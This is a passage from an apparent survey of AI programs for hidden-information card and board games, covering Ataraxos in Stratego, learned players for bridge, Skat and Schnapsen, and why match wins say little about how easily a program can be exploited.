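Xinxin samples deals as PIMC does but evaluates them with a tree search. In Hearts, the network beat Xinxin even without searching and took only 71 milliseconds per turn. The full program would lead by about 31 points over a game to 100.

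In Skat, players that started training from random play soon learned never to bid. They can choose from almost 70 bids, only a few of which suit any given hand, and a declarer who then picks a contract and discards at random will nearly always lose. If nobody bids, everyone scores zero, but nobody gets any practice as declarer, so bidding never becomes worthwhile.

Rebstock and colleagues started again with games that included XSkat, the simple rule-based program. The players then learned to bid but remained much weaker than Kermit, which had learned to evaluate hands from millions of human games. The matches included the auction, so they do not show how much of the loss came from card play.

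The search finds a best reply to the players that the transformer has learned to predict, which is different from finding an equilibrium. An opponent who anticipates the transformer's predictions could exploit the search, as Ann can exploit Bob when he assumes she always leads the 3 from 3 and 2. Training against a mixture of earlier versions makes the predictions less dependent on one opponent but doesn't remove this risk.

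GO-MCTS also played The Crew, a cooperative trick-taking game with 50 missions. Adding search raised the network's success rate in every mission, but the program was still weaker than an average experienced human.

### Ataraxos

Stratego is a two-player board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, so methods that need a value for every possible private hand cannot handle it. Sokota and colleagues built a Stratego program called Ataraxos, first described in 2025 and revised in 2026.

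The program learns its strategy through damped self-play. Both the pull towards random play and the updates start large and shrink as training continues. When the pull weakened too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then randomised too little, which limited further learning and often made it easy to exploit.

A second network, the belief network, learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces one at a time, taking its earlier guesses into account. It can therefore represent connections between the pieces that are lost when a program multiplies separate probabilities, as in the example of the two black jacks in Skat.

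To choose a move, Ataraxos samples arrangements from the belief network. It tries each candidate move in these arrangements, lets the policy network play both sides for up to 40 moves, and estimates who is winning. The simulated players do not see each other's pieces. The program then applies one more step of the damped update to the current decision and picks its move at random according to the resulting probabilities.

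The last step also pulls the new strategy towards the policy network's original choice. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points predicts a score of about 64%, the network alone rated 2095 and the full search 2218. Without that pull, the search's rating fell to 1733 because it exploited quirks of the policy network that other opponents did not share. Replacing the belief network with one that assumed random play lowered the rating by only 70 points.

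Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player of all time. Niemeijer had three weeks, knew that the program would not adapt to him, and earned extra money for each win or draw. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000.

The same approach set new records in Hanabi with two to five players. In dou dizhu, the shedding game that Cowling and colleagues had used to test tree search, it beat the previous best program, PerfectDou, by 0.20 points per deal (standard error 0.015).

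None of these is a trick-taking game, but parts of the method might carry over. A belief network could propose deals in bridge or Skat without listing every possible one, and the search doesn't solve those deals as if all the cards were visible. In dou dizhu, a landlord plays against two partners who cannot see each other's cards, much as the declarer plays against the defenders in Skat. Hanabi depends on partners exchanging information, as bridge does.

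The convergence proof covers only two-player zero-sum games, so it doesn't apply to partnerships or to Skat's three-way auction. Bridge partners who learn together may also develop signals that nobody can explain, but the rules require a pair to disclose its agreements. In Skat, a stronger pull towards random bidding might stop players from giving up on bidding too early, but random bids would still lose many points until the players' card play improved.

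### Learned players for bridge, Skat and Schnapsen

In bridge, learning has worked well for the auction. The network in *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* (2024) beat WBridge5 by 1.24 IMPs per deal over 1,000 deals. The best earlier network had beaten it by 0.85. With a standard deviation of 5.5 IMPs per deal, the standard error over 1,000 deals is about 0.17, so the 2024 network's lead over WBridge5 is clear. One of the earlier networks had led by 0.25 over 64 deals, where the standard error would be about 0.7.

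Learning plays a smaller part in Edelkamp's Skat program. In October 2026, he was still developing a network that would estimate where the hidden cards are. One planned version would use the network's most confident estimates to rule out some card locations entirely, which would carry the same risk as his hand-written rules.

Schnapsen is a two-player trick-taking game with 20 cards. Each player holds five cards and draws a replacement after each trick until the stock runs out. Each player can then work out the other's hand. In *From Imitation to Interaction*, Klačan and Zhang (2026) used a slightly simplified version in which players cannot close the stock early. They trained small networks with one hidden layer to beat RdeepBot, a program that samples deals and looks ahead with random play.

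Networks that learned to imitate RdeepBot from 20,000 of its games won 29% to 42% of their games against it. Networks of the same size that learned by playing 1.2 million games against RdeepBot did much better, and the best of them won 57.21% of 10,000 games against the version that searched deepest.

That version of RdeepBot sampled only four deals per move, so it was a fairly weak opponent. In a separate test at a lower search depth, one network beat versions that sampled up to 80 deals. The networks trained against a fixed opponent rather than by self-play, so they may have learned to exploit patterns in RdeepBot's play. The paper attributes its best results to deeper lookahead. However, it describes the networks both as separately trained and as sharing weights, which makes it hard to tell what caused the improvement.

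### What winning matches can show

Match results can be a misleading measure of strength, especially when the opponent is weak. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), language models wrote and improved programs for several games. One of the resulting bridge programs overvalued suit bids and kept bidding grand slams it could not make. With search added, it beat the version without search in about 80% of games. It lost more than 5,000 points per deal against WBridge5.

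*A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani, 2026) reports a similar gap in gin rummy, which is not a trick-taking game. Its self-play programs beat random play more than 99% of the time, but the best won only about 34% of games against a fixed expert program they had never trained against.

Beating a strong opponent is better evidence, but Hyperborean's results in poker showed that matches are a poor guide to exploitability. Computing exploitability exactly requires a pass through the whole game tree. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead used search and reinforcement learning to train an opponent to beat a given program. The results converged to the true exploitability in small games, and in large ones the trained opponent learned to exploit even an AlphaZero program, the kind that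 had mastered chess and Go.

Such an opponent gives a lower bound. Let u(x, y) be the payoff that opponent strategy x earns against the program's strategy y, and let v be the value of the game to the opponent. Then

exploitability of y = max_x u(x, y) − v ≥ u(x̂, y) − v

for any trained opponent x̂. If the players alternate seats in a zero-sum game, v averages zero, so the opponent's average winnings are themselves an estimate of the bound.

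The bound can be far too low. If Ann always leads the 3 from 3 and 2, the true exploitability is a third of a point. A trained Bob who has learned only to duck every low lead averages 1 point, the equilibrium value, and so finds no weakness. If he also learns to take the 2, he averages 4/3 points, which reveals the full exploitability. A failed attack may therefore mean that the program is sound or that the attacker did not learn enough.

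Attacking a bridge or Skat program is even harder, because the best reply to a declarer is a joint plan for two defenders, and finding one is NP-hard in general. In Hearts, a trained opponent can show how much one player gains by changing strategy while the other three keep theirs. But Hearts has no single value that a strategy guarantees, so a small gain would not mean that the program is safe against three opponents who all change their play.

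GO-MCTS beat xinxin in Hearts, but Rebstock and colleagues did not train opponents to exploit it, so their results don't establish how hard it is to exploit. Niemeijer had a chance to look for weaknesses in Ataraxos and found few he could use, but 20 games against one human are a much weaker test than millions of games against a program trained to beat it.
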